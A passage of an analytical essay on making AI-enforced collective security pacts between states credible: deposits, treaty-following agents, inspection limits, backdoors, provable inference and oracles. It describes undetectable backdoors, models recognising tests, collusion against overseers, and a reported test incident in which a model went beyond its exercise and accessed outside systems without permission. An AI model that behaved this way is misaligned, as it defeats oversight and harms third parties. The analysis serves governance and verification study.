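Members that rely on a smart contract have to trust the people who run the blockchain. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how these operators behave when large sums are at stake. An operator decides the order in which transactions take effect and often sees them beforehand, so it can simulate the results and profit by placing its own transaction just before or after someone else's. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, an auctioneer with the same advantage can wait for all the bids and then insert a false one just below the highest. In a pact, an operator could let a member withdraw its deposit moments before the forfeit took effect.

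A blockchain can require a cryptographic proof that each step was correct, or it can check for cheating afterwards and penalise it. In 2023 such proofs made even small language models run 10 to 20 times slower, so most working systems relied on penalties. Sun and colleagues warn that penalties fail when one act of cheating can bring in far more than the cheater stands to lose, and cite a case in which this caused a $20 million loss. Collective security is especially exposed to this problem because attacks are rare but the stakes are enormous when one comes.

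Patell and Guest identify three further difficulties with deposits:

- *When to return it.* A state that knows the date can wait until it has its money back and then attack. They suggest a deposit that the owner can use without ever taking it back, such as AI chips in a foreign country. The owner would run its programs on them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach.
- *How large to make it.* If powerful AI brings rapid economic growth, a sum that is painful today may soon be trivial. In the pact of ten, a deposit of 3 is enough, but if all the stakes grew tenfold, a member would gain 20 by staying out, and the same deposit would no longer deter it. The deposits would have to grow with the members' economies.
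- *How to protect it.* A state strong enough to attack its rivals may be strong enough to take its deposit back. The holder could destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed an attack, which would force the attacker to strike the victim and the holder at the same time.

### Agents trained to follow a treaty

Developers could build the commitment into an agent's behaviour instead of controlling the agent from outside. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes that states deploy agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. Before acting, such an agent would look for provisions that its plan might violate and compare their plausible readings. It might also consult the rulings of an arbitral body. It would then estimate the likelihood of a breach and refuse to act if that likelihood exceeded the legal risk the treaty allowed.

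They list mutual defence commitments among the obligations that such agents could help states keep, and write that treaties could compel agents as well as constrain them. But their definition of a treaty-following agent covers only refusal, and their procedure ends with the agent either refusing a plan or going ahead with it. If a government decides to stay out of a war, the agent has no plan to examine.

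The agent would have to treat inaction as a possible breach, and then act against its government's orders. If it began a blockade its government had forbidden, it would take the country into a war. That is a much greater power than the power to refuse to launch an illegal attack, since refusing leaves the country at peace.

A duty to act does have the advantage that others can easily see whether a member has fulfilled it. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that if a treaty required regular transfers, the recipients would soon notice when they stopped. Members of a pact would likewise know quickly who had failed to help. A ban on cyberattacks is harder to police because the victim may not be able to tell whose agents were responsible.

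This approach binds the agent's dispositions, so the other members must trust the developers who trained it and the government that runs it. The evidence on models available by 2025 gives them little reason for that trust. Some models behaved differently when they recognised a test, and the reasoning they wrote out did not always match how they had reached an answer. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models about customary international law, the unwritten rules that follow from what states do and regard as legally required. The models described the correct method but, when pressed, turned out to have searched the general literature instead, including reports by non-profit organisations.

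Training can also make models favour answers their users want to hear. An agent with this tendency might find a strained reading of the treaty that lets its government stay out.

### Arbitrators, redesign and delegates

Leskelä suggests that if AI systems remained too complex to understand one another, several of similar ability could jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them. It would judge whether each system's commitments were genuine. Since all of them would watch the construction, none could easily bias the arbitrator. It would only verify commitments, not punish anyone, so even agents that disagree about what the rules should be might accept it.

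It is unclear how much more capable the arbitrator would have to be. Leskelä notes that researchers still could not fully explain the behaviour of a roundworm with 302 nerve cells, although they had mapped all the connections between them. An arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on an agent's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour. It would also have to grow as the agents grew, and they would maintain it only while it brought them more than it consumed. Leskelä suggests they might need it only for a transitional period, until they had made most of the commitments worth making. A pact against attack would need it for longer, because its members would have to keep checking that the commitments still held.

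Chains of trust might make verification easier. If agent A understands agent B because they share components, and B trusts agent C because of their past dealings, then A and C can verify their agreements through B. But trust weakens with each link. If each link is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, both links are right only about 90% of the time.

An agent could also redesign itself so that others could understand it. Leskelä thinks early AI systems might be bad at making commitments even if they surpass humans in other ways, and that their successors might improve because transparency would bring them better deals. With this approach, the agent's own decision process binds it, and the other members must trust that they have understood that process correctly.

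A member of a pact could also put its forces under a delegate that, unlike the member, values enforcement for its own sake. Economists have studied a similar arrangement in companies whose managers are responsible for keeping the company in the market, not for its profits. Competitors know that such a manager will resist them even if profits suffer. This is one of the few devices that would produce action and not just refusal, because enforcement would be no sacrifice for the delegate. It works only if the member cannot dismiss the delegate, so the member would still need some way to bind itself.

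### Acting through successors and other agents

A member might leave its bound system untouched and act through a different one. Maas and Olasunkanmi give the example of a government that sends a forbidden task to another department's agents. Patell and Guest describe a slower route, in which a bound system helps develop a successor without the commitment.

A treaty could close the first route by covering every agent a state deploys, or every agent operating from its territory, but the other members would then have far more to check. For successors, Patell and Guest consider a rule that each system may help build a new one only if the new one carries the same guarantee. They expect this to be extremely difficult, because developers cannot reliably control the behaviour of even one generation of AI. It would also be dangerous, since it would make mistakes harder to correct and could lock in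 badly chosen or malicious rules.

A gate deals with successors more easily because its guarantee doesn't depend on which agent is inside. If a new model takes over the old one's tools, the same limits apply to it. But the gate's effectiveness depends on how much of the member's money and equipment is behind it. If a member keeps half its fleet outside, it can let any system command those ships.

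Another approach, from lawyers, is to attribute the agent's acts to its owner. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the acts of its official organs, even when they exceed their authority, and of others who act on its instructions or under its control. In principle, intent makes no difference. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that these rules should cover AI agents too. They advise against making agents legal persons under international law, because that would blur the responsibility of the states behind them. A pact could likewise treat a breach by any agent under a member's control as the member's own.

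Attribution becomes harder when agents from many organisations deal with one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, compares agents governed by a single organisation, agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, and agents on open networks with no central authority. The further an agent moves from its own organisation, the fewer of the necessary controls that organisation can apply alone. A sympathetic company, or an anonymous agent on an open network, could help an aggressor without being under any member's control.

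### Side agreements

An attacker could pay members to stand aside. In the pact of ten, a member with a deposit of 3 saves 2 by standing aside but forfeits the deposit, so it loses 1 overall. Any bribe above 1 would persuade it.

An irrevocable commitment prevents this because a bribe can no longer change what the member does. An attacker that knows this may instead bribe whoever still has a choice, such as the operators of a blockchain or the people who maintain a gate. Sun and colleagues discuss intermediaries that vouch for agents whose code must stay private. Such an intermediary can accept bribes to misreport with almost no risk, since no single agent can prove that the intermediary cheated.

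The members could divide that power among several operators. Suppose there are ten, and a member forfeits its deposit only if seven of them agree. An attacker would have to bribe four operators to block a penalty, and seven to take an innocent member's deposit. Requiring nine to agree would protect innocent members better, but two bribed operators could then block every penalty.

Two members could also secretly agree to soften sanctions on each other. One might stop buying the other's exports, as the pact requires, but lend it the money it would have spent through an affiliated company. To prevent this, the pact would need a clause that also covers loans and affiliates, because binding members more tightly to the existing sanctions would not stop such loans.

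### Gaps in the contract

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not settle what should happen in every possible situation. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to AI alignment in 2019, and Ciliberto and colleagues cite their work for the point that no contract specifies everything its parties care about. Perfect enforcement does not help if the contract is wrong, and capable agents make the problem worse, because an agent that looks for the best action the clauses allow will tend to find where the clauses fail to express what the parties wanted.

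Suppose a pact bans oil sales to an aggressor. A member's agent could double its sales to a neighbouring country that resells the oil to the aggressor, and each of the agent's sales would pass the gate.

Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a loophole in which a sophisticated agent might reason that the treaty does not bind it, because it has not signed the treaty and is not legally an organ of the state that did. Private companies can already argue that they have no direct duties under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The simplest fix is to state in the treaty which AI agents it covers, by model family or by individual registration. Attributing the agents' acts to the state would close the loophole more completely.

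A contract can also specify results instead of listing forbidden acts, as the travel contract does by setting a total budget. A pact could require that none of its members' oil reach the aggressor by any route. This would stop the sales through the neighbour, but each seller would then need a model of what the neighbour might do with the oil. If the model includes the possibility of resale, even honest sales to the neighbour will be ruled out. The members therefore have to choose between a narrow clause that allows indirect sales to the aggressor and a broad one that blocks legitimate trade.

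Judges fill the gaps in ordinary contracts as they appear. The members of a pact could appoint someone to do the same, or agree in advance on a fixed procedure for questions of judgement. But whoever interprets a duty can also weaken it, as the League's members did after 1921, so at the least, no member should interpret its own duty. The members also need to examine the text before they bind themselves, because one of them may have proposed clauses that look neutral but favour that member.

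### Arrangements made before the check

An agent may be fully transparent when others inspect it and still have prepared a way out of its commitment. Leskelä warns that it would take a lot of resources to verify that an agent had not secretly changed something in its surroundings before redesigning itself. For example, it might have set up an independent fund to compensate a future aggressor, and nothing in the agent's code would reveal the plan. Leskelä thinks requiring agents to disclose every relevant fact about the world would be impossibly strict.

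*Proof-Carrying Contracts* offers a partial answer. The contract is inactive when the parties sign it. The Airlock first checks that the conditions for starting are met, for instance that it holds the deposit. If they are not, it returns whatever it holds, and the contract never begins. A party therefore gains nothing by tampering with the deposit beforehand, but the check does not cover a fund that the Airlock never held.

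The pact could cover such cases by making members liable for the effects of any arrangement they had made earlier. If the fund paid the aggressor, the member that set it up would lose its deposit. The other members would need evidence of who that was, but they would not have to find the fund in advance.

The opposite problem is that a member may change its code after the others have inspected it, so a single inspection on joining is not enough. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) counts this problem among the weaknesses of commitments that rely on reading source code.

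### An owner that replaces the system

The simplest way round a commitment is for the owner to switch the system off and install another. The owner might be a company under new management or a state with a new government. Reid and colleagues' study excludes cases in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, but a pact must cover them. Patell and Guest stress that even sincere promises may not last, because leaders are replaced or change their minds, and because a state that becomes much stronger has less to fear from breaking its word.

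The parties to a pact could respond by putting the gate and the deposits under the control of a third party. An owner that withdrew its system would then leave its property behind. Few governments would accept this for anything important. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely today to give up so much sovereignty, and they doubt that it should.

But the commitment does not have to be perfect. In the earlier example of a guardian and an attacker, a probability of punishment above 60% deterred an attack. If the attacker believes the guardian's owner would override the system one time in five, the probability is still 80%, which is high enough to deter an attack. Patell and Guest likewise argue that reassurance may need to last only until the balance of power has changed. Making a system expensive to replace may therefore be enough, as long as the expense still matters to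 the owner when the attack comes.

There is also a good reason to let owners replace their systems. Members may discover mistakes in a pact only later, and they could not repair a system that nobody can replace. One compromise is to allow withdrawal after a notice period longer than any response to an attack would take. A member could then correct or leave the pact in peacetime, but could not excuse itself once an attack had begun. The League had a two-year notice period, but its members could evade their duties without leaving. In a pact with working gates and deposits, a member that wanted to avoid its duties would have to give notice, and the others could prepare before the notice expired.

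## What inspection can establish

The other members can rely on a gate, a deposit or a trained disposition only if they can check that it is in place and what it will do. The theory of program games assumes they can by letting each program read the other's full code. Members of a real pact would know less. They might be able to question another member's AI system without seeing its parameters, or know only which company built it.

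### Programs that see each other only in part

Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to cases like these, which they call partial transparency. Each program receives a belief instead of the other program's text. The belief is a list of programs the other player might have submitted, with a probability for each. A transparency map determines which belief each submitted program produces. If the belief always gives probability 1 to the actual program, the game is the ordinary program game. If the belief is the same whatever the other player submits, it reveals nothing, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the original game.

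Each program then needs a rule for dealing with doubt. In the model, it works out what it would do against every program on the list, and cooperates if the combined probability of those it would cooperate with meets a minimum, called its caution level. Suppose the list gives 85% to programs that provably cooperate and 15% to a defector. A proof-based program with a caution level of 80% cooperates, and one with a level of 90% defects. The first no longer has the guarantee that made the original design attractive, since its actual opponent may be the defector.

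An undetectable deviation changes what a program does without changing anything the other side can observe about it. A player *has undetectable deviations* if, for any program it might submit, any belief it might receive and any action it might prefer, another program takes that action and looks the same to the other side. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria (those in which neither player picks a program at random) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

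Suppose two programs cooperate with each other, and then one player swaps its program for a lookalike that defects. The other program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates, and the player who swapped gets 3 instead of 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium. A pair of programs that always defect is still an equilibrium.

Members of a pact could know a great deal about each other's systems and be no better able to tell whether those systems will shirk. A system's maker, size and training data are useless as evidence if a version that shirks would share all three. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the principle in contract economics that an additional signal improves a contract only if it adds information about what the agent did.

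The theorem applies only if every program has a lookalike that inspection can't distinguish from it. If inspection can identify even one program with certainty, the theorem no longer rules out cooperation, though this doesn't guarantee cooperation.

In black-box testing, an inspector sees only how a system responds to chosen inputs. A player can therefore change its program's behaviour on every other input without the inspector noticing. Testing can deter betrayal only if the program cannot tell test inputs from those of a real encounter, and some AI systems do recognise tests. This is a particular problem for a pact, because an inspector would struggle to imitate the troop movements, market panic and weeks of news reports that would come with a real attack on a member.

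### A sharp threshold in the experiments

Duclaux and colleagues returned to their library of eight programs to find out how much transparency cooperation needs. They made each program uncertain about which opponent it faced, in two ways. Under behavioural signals, a program's belief about its opponent is spread over programs that act alike, measured by the number of opponents against which their actions differ. Under syntactic signals, it is spread over programs with similar code, measured by the edits needed to turn one into the other.

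They measured transparency on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Identifying one program out of eight takes three bits, so at a transparency of 0.5 the signal supplies 1.5 bits on average. They raised transparency in steps of 0.01 and calculated the equilibria at each step for nine caution levels. They also simulated populations in which successful programs spread.

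Full cooperation appeared abruptly. With a caution level of 80% and behavioural signals, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. The lowest transparency that allowed full cooperation rose with caution:

| Caution level | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
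| 60% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling and both sides cooperated about 20% of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, as it does when programs can read each other completely.

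The bottom row is discouraging for a pact. Members that insist on certainty get no cooperation until inspection is perfect, while members that accept some doubt can cooperate with much less information but are exposed to whatever the inspection missed. What they inspect also matters. Similar code was the better guide for programs with low caution, and similar behaviour was the better guide for those with high caution.

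These numbers come from eight very small programs, none of which was written to pass for another and then defect. They also depend on an assumption about how long proofs of failure must be, which is an unsolved problem. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, so there is no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency helps in general. It lets programs respond to more deviations, but it also changes their inputs and so may change what they do.

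### How reliable must inspection be?

A simpler calculation brings in what the betrayer stands to gain. Suppose a member can install a system that looks loyal and will betray the pact. Inspectors catch the disguise with probability *d*. The betrayal wins *G* if they miss it and 0 if they catch it, while honest cooperation pays 2. Betrayal is worth (1 − *d*) × *G* on average, so inspection deters it only if

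*d* > (*G* − 2)/*G*.

| Prize for an undetected betrayal (*G*) | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% |

A fairly unreliable inspector is good enough for the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where the prize is 3. But the reliability required grows with the prize, and collective security is meant for cases where the prize is largest. For a member that could seize a neighbour's territory or disable all its rivals at once, the prize would be closer to 100 than to 3.

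Penalties can make up for weak inspection. If a member that is caught also loses a deposit of *L*, the condition becomes *d* > (*G* − 2)/(*G* + *L*). For a prize of 100, a deposit of 50 lowers the required detection rate from 98% to about 65%, and a deposit of 100 lowers it to 49%.

False alarms, by contrast, raise the required detection rate. If inspectors wrongly reject honest members one time in ten, leaving them with 0, honest members average only 1.8. For a prize of 3, the required rate then rises from 33% to 40%.

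Deterrence depends on the detection rate that a potential betrayer expects. *Translucent Players* (2016) builds a theory of cooperation on such expectations. A player that planned to cooperate but is considering defecting assigns some probability to the other player noticing and defecting in return. With the payoffs used here, it cooperates if that probability is above one-third, even if nobody could in fact have noticed. Conversely, an inspection method that nobody knows about won't prevent a betrayal, even if it is good enough to catch one.

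Repeated inspections help only if they fail for different reasons. Six independent checks that each catch half of all disguises would together catch 98.4%. Six runs of the same check may catch no more than a single run would, because a disguise that gets past it once will probably get past it again. Members would do better to combine methods with little in common, such as security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers.

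### Why large networks resist proof

A proof would settle the matter because it covers every input, including those no tester thought of. The conditional programs in the theory are short enough for such proofs. The code that runs a large neural network is also fairly short, but the network's behaviour depends mostly on its parameters, the numbers set by training, and a large language model can have hundreds of billions of them.

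Checking every input is infeasible, because a model that distinguishes 100,000 word fragments has 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 fragments. A proof has to cover huge groups of inputs at once, which is possible only if the network treats them with some regularity. Programmers build such regularities into ordinary software so that they can understand it. But training rewards only good answers, so it has no tendency to produce a structure that is easy to reason about.

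It is also hard to specify what the proof should establish. To turn "the system will enforce the pact when a member is attacked" into a mathematical statement, somebody would have to define an attack in terms of the text, images and measurements that reach the network.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s, is a more fundamental limit. No procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever betray the pact. For any other program, one could write a new program that runs it and then betrays the pact. The new program betrays the pact only if the original finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that this is impossible.

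This theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but it allows proofs about particular programs, and designers can write programs that are easy to check. It does not strictly apply to a single pass through a neural network, which always finishes after a fixed number of steps. A single pass is hard to check because of the network's size. The theorem does apply to agents that can keep running and storing information without limit. Undecidable cases are fairly harmless for members that cooperate only on proof, because they withhold cooperation in those cases.

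### Hidden behaviour

A member might also design its system to defeat inspection, for example by adding a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes a program behave differently when it receives a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved two results about backdoors, both under standard cryptographic assumptions.

If inspectors can only test a model, whoever trains it can hide a backdoor from them using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless an input carries a valid signature. To find such an input, a tester would have to forge a signature, which signature schemes are designed to prevent.

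The second result is more troubling because it applies even to inspectors with full access to the model's parameters and training data. For certain learning methods that begin by drawing random numbers, a dishonest trainer can follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data, tamper only with the random numbers, and plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection can detect.

Publishing a system's parameters therefore does not always provide the full transparency that the theory assumes. The other members may know exactly which program they face and still be unable to work out what it does. A backdoor that made a system stand aside during one particular attack would, in practice, be an undetectable deviation.

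The second result applies to particular, fairly simple methods, and it shows what a dishonest trainer could do, not what any developer has done. In 2024 Kalavasis and colleagues extended undetectable backdoors to neural networks and language models, using a stronger cryptographic assumption. The same year, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that for some learning tasks one can remove a backdoor's effect without finding the backdoor. Members of a pact could also generate the random numbers for training jointly, by combining strings that each member chose. This would prevent a trainer from planting a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers, provided that the members could verify that the training had used theirs.

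### Proving which program ran

Cryptography is more helpful in establishing which program produced a result. One method is remote attestation, which uses a chip containing a secret key that its manufacturer installed. When software starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with the key. The other members compare this fingerprint with that of the program they inspected. They have to trust the manufacturer, and trust that the owner cannot extract the key from a chip in its possession.

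Mathematical proofs of a computation do not depend on the chip. Until recently they were far too slow for large models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still put the best of them at thousands of times slower than simply running the model. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It works in three steps:

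1. The provider commits to a model by publishing a short cryptographic summary of its parameters. It cannot later change the parameters without the summary ceasing to match.
2. With each response, the provider supplies a proof that the committed model produced it.
3. The recipient checks the proof without rerunning the model. The proof doesn't reveal the parameters.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them to process each word fragment. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the initial commitment takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 fragments is about 19 megabytes, and a recipient can check it in about 17 seconds. Producing proofs required about 72 times as much work per chip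 as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

That overhead is too high for most everyday uses, but a pact could accept it because enforcement decisions are rare and may need only a few pages of text. Proofs would also expose a member that changes its system after the others have inspected it, because a decision by the new system would not match the published summary. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a similar point about audits. A proof of which version is running would show an auditor whether it is the one that outside evaluators tested or a modified version to which their results no longer apply.

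The proof covers one response to one prompt, so it doesn't show how the same model would respond to future prompts. A member could also give its system false reports that nothing had happened, and then prove, correctly, that the agreed model returned a decision not to act. Or the member could run a second, unreported system on other machines.

### Judging what a system will do

Inspectors have to rely on tests, records of past behaviour and what they can learn about a system's internal workings to predict how it will behave in new situations. Several assessments published in 2026 give an idea of how much these methods can establish.

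Tests can measure how often a model behaves in a certain way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and did things that affected real people and organisations.

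An inspector who ran the exercise once would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a system misbehaves in 21% of runs, an inspector needs 17 independent runs to have a 98% chance of seeing at least one case. If it misbehaved once in 10,000 runs, the same chance would require about 39,000 runs. A system that broke the pact only in circumstances the tests never reproduced would pass every test.

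Records can be incomplete even when nobody is hiding anything. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which its models had got into outside computer systems without permission, and found three. In August, while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, the company noticed transcripts that the search had missed, and they contained a fourth case. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Four cases are too few to give a detection rate. But this was a developer searching its own records, with full access and a strong interest in a complete answer, and a pact's inspectors would often have neither. The gap came to light because an outside organisation was about to look, which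 counts in favour of outside inspection.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing from its internal activity. They look for patterns that correspond to particular concepts, then strengthen or suppress them to see whether the behaviour changes. This could be useful for a pact because it might reveal whether a system had recognised an exercise as an exercise, which its answers alone would not show. Duclaux and colleagues expect such tools to identify features of a model's computation that other agents could reason about, but in November 2026 they still counted this among the work needed before their theory could apply to large networks. A partial explanation of a network can also miss the part that matters, so interpretability is better at finding problems than at ruling them out.

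The best evidence on what all these methods achieve together comes from a review of Anthropic's safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. It listed several ways this could be wrong: the models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believed, they might recognise tests more often, and misalignment that appeared only in certain contexts might be harder to find. The last two possibilities would matter most for a pact.

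Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or training. They found that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and used only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages but did neither.

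This is weak support for self-binding. An assurance based on a system's limited abilities no longer holds once the system improves, whereas a pact needs members that are both powerful and predictable. The findings also do not suggest that inspectors could catch 98% of the disguises prepared by a determined member, since Anthropic was trying to find problems, not hide them.

More access does not necessarily bring certainty. In November METR published another review, this time of the report's section on AI systems that automate AI research, after seeing a private version of the report and extensive internal data. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration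 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### What disclosure gives away

Inspection also creates risks for the member that allows it. Someone who obtains a system's parameters can copy it, remove its safeguards or search for inputs that make it fail. An aggressor with an exact copy of a member's enforcement system could test attacks on the copy until one drew no response.

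An alliance can share such material among its members and keep it from the enemy. Collective security doesn't allow this, because the future attacker may be a member and could then inspect anything open to all members.

Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published assessment, saying that it could help other developers advance faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them rested on removed material, but readers had to take its word for what the material showed. In its October review, examples missing from the public version of the risk report had led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so members that saw only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much.

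A shared inspector can reduce these losses, because each member discloses its secrets to one outsider instead of to all its rivals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a modest precedent, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents they used internally. These competitors accepted the same evaluator, but they were not relying on its findings for their survival. States would demand more from an inspector. They would also fear it more, because an inspector that held every member's secrets would be a valuable target for spies.

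Duclaux and colleagues are cautious for a different reason, which is that AI systems might cover up for each other. The transparency that lets systems trust each other to enforce a pact would also make it easier for them to collude against their overseers. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat how much agents can learn about each other as something for designers to control.

### Inspecting only the part that enforces

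Members may not need to inspect the whole agent if they put enforcement in a small separate program. This program could hold a deposit or control export permits, and impose the penalty when it receives a finding that an attack has taken place. The Airlock in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* is roughly this kind of program.

A narrow module avoids most of the difficulties with neural networks. Its designers can write it to make proofs about it easy, and because it isn't trained, a dishonest trainer can't plant a backdoor in it. It need not contain trade secrets or reveal how strong the member is, so the member can publish it. An attacker who reads it learns only that the penalty will follow, which the members want attackers to know.

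This fits the theory of partial transparency, in which the kind of information matters as much as the amount. Learning whether another program will cooperate supplies at most one of the three bits needed to identify it among eight, but the proof-based program needs only that answer. Similarly, if a published module controls a member's export permits, the member cannot secretly change what happens to them, however little the others know about the rest of its systems.

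Even a small program needs careful checking. FlashProve includes a verifier written in Lean, with a proof that it accepts only the statements covered by the system's security theorem. But Pogorelec notes that the system exists in three versions (the paper, the formal protocol and the code that runs) and that the developers do not promise that all three agree. Somebody has to compare them by hand. The amount people must check by hand can be small relative to the size of the proof. In the formalisation by Duclaux and colleagues, readers who trust Lean and an existing library of logic need to examine ten basic definitions and the statements of the theorems, while the computer checks the rest.

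The module guarantees only what it controls, so a member's other systems could still give an aggressor intelligence or repair the aggressor's networks. The module also cannot determine by itself whether an attack has happened. If a large neural network does that, the members still have to inspect it.

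## Deciding by rule that an attack has happened, and acting on it

The finding that sets off a penalty has to come from outside the program that imposes it. If the finding is wrong, a pact that nobody can disobey will punish the wrong party or fail to respond.

### Why code has to be told about the world

One program can read another because both are data, but a person or a device has to record an invasion as data before any code can respond to it. Developers of smart contracts call this the oracle problem. An oracle is any service that supplies a blockchain with facts from outside. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a book about government by blockchain, compares oracles to sense organs and gives the example of a contract that can pay for a delivery of orange juice but needs someone at the factory to enter how pure the juice is. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) points out that a blockchain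 may have no way to tell that a sensor has broken or a person has lied.

The guarantee that Ciliberto and colleagues prove for their Airlock has the same gap, since it assumes that the Airlock's records describe the world correctly. The parties have to determine by other means whether the records are correct.

The wording of the record also matters. "Three monitoring stations reported an attack at noon" stays true even if the stations were mistaken, while "a member is under attack" may be false from the start or become false by evening. A pact that acts on reports is easier to automate, but it punishes the innocent whenever the reports are wrong. It also needs a rule for when to stop, and to apply that rule, somebody has to report that the attacker's army has withdrawn.

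### Sensors, votes and experts

The simplest oracle is a single source, such as a satellite that monitors a border. In *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, a review of the designs developers have tried, Caldarelli (2025) notes that a single source is also a single point of failure. An early service called Oraclize used secure hardware and cryptography to prove that data had arrived unaltered from its source. Such a proof can show that a satellite image wasn't altered in transit, but not whether the tanks in it are real or inflatable decoys.

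Several reporters are harder to fool than one. Orisi, an early design for Bitcoin, relied on a group of them, but they could collude, and because they were anonymous, one operator could pose as many. The members of a pact are known, so it can prevent such posing by giving votes to owners rather than to individual AI systems, which are easy to copy.

Collusion is harder to prevent because the members have a stake in the answer. If six of nine members must confirm an attack, four that would rather not act can block enforcement by voting that nothing happened. They would have the same freedom that the League's members gave themselves in 1921. Paying for honest votes may not solve this. Such schemes usually reward agreement with the other voters, because there is no known right answer to check votes against, so a voter that expects the others to deny an attack does best by denying it too.

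Ciliberto and colleagues suggest appointing an "expert", a procedure that the parties fix when they sign. In their travel contract, a particular AI model with a particular prompt rates the hotels, and the parties treat its verdict as true. The Airlock records each verdict, so asking again with the same evidence gives the same answer. The members of a pact could likewise choose a model, a prompt and a list of admissible evidence in peacetime, when none of them knows whom the verdict will hurt.

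The way evidence is presented can sway the expert. A hotel can write its description to get a favourable judgment from the model, and an aggressor can disguise an invasion as a military exercise. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing the expert on borderline and deliberately misleading cases, specifying which evidence it receives, limiting repeated requests and stating when new evidence reopens a case. These precautions make the expert harder to manipulate, but nobody has yet measured by how much. Caldarelli expects better AI to help with spotting anomalies and choosing sources, but it won't solve the problem completely, because a model that receives only false reports has no other information to correct them with.

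A fixed expert that uses sensors with several different owners seems the best of these arrangements for a pact, because no member can alter the verdict by changing its mind. The members still have to agree on what the expert should look for.

### A list of forbidden acts

The *Convention for the Definition of Aggression* (1933), which the Soviet Union and seven other states signed in London, comes close to a definition that a program could apply. Under it, the aggressor is the state that first does one of five things:

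- declares war on another state
- invades its territory
- attacks its territory, ships or aircraft
- blockades its coasts or ports
- supports armed bands that have invaded it, or refuses to act against them.

No political, military or economic reason excuses the act. An annex rules out particular excuses in advance, among them revolutions, boycotts and financial disputes.

Applying even so short a list requires knowing who acted first. On 26 November 1939, shells fell on Mainila, a Soviet village near the Finnish border. The Red Army had fired them, but the Soviet Union blamed Finland and used the incident to justify invading four days later. Both countries were parties to the convention, which listed an attack on another state's territory as aggression, so a program that accepted the Soviet report would have named Finland as the aggressor.

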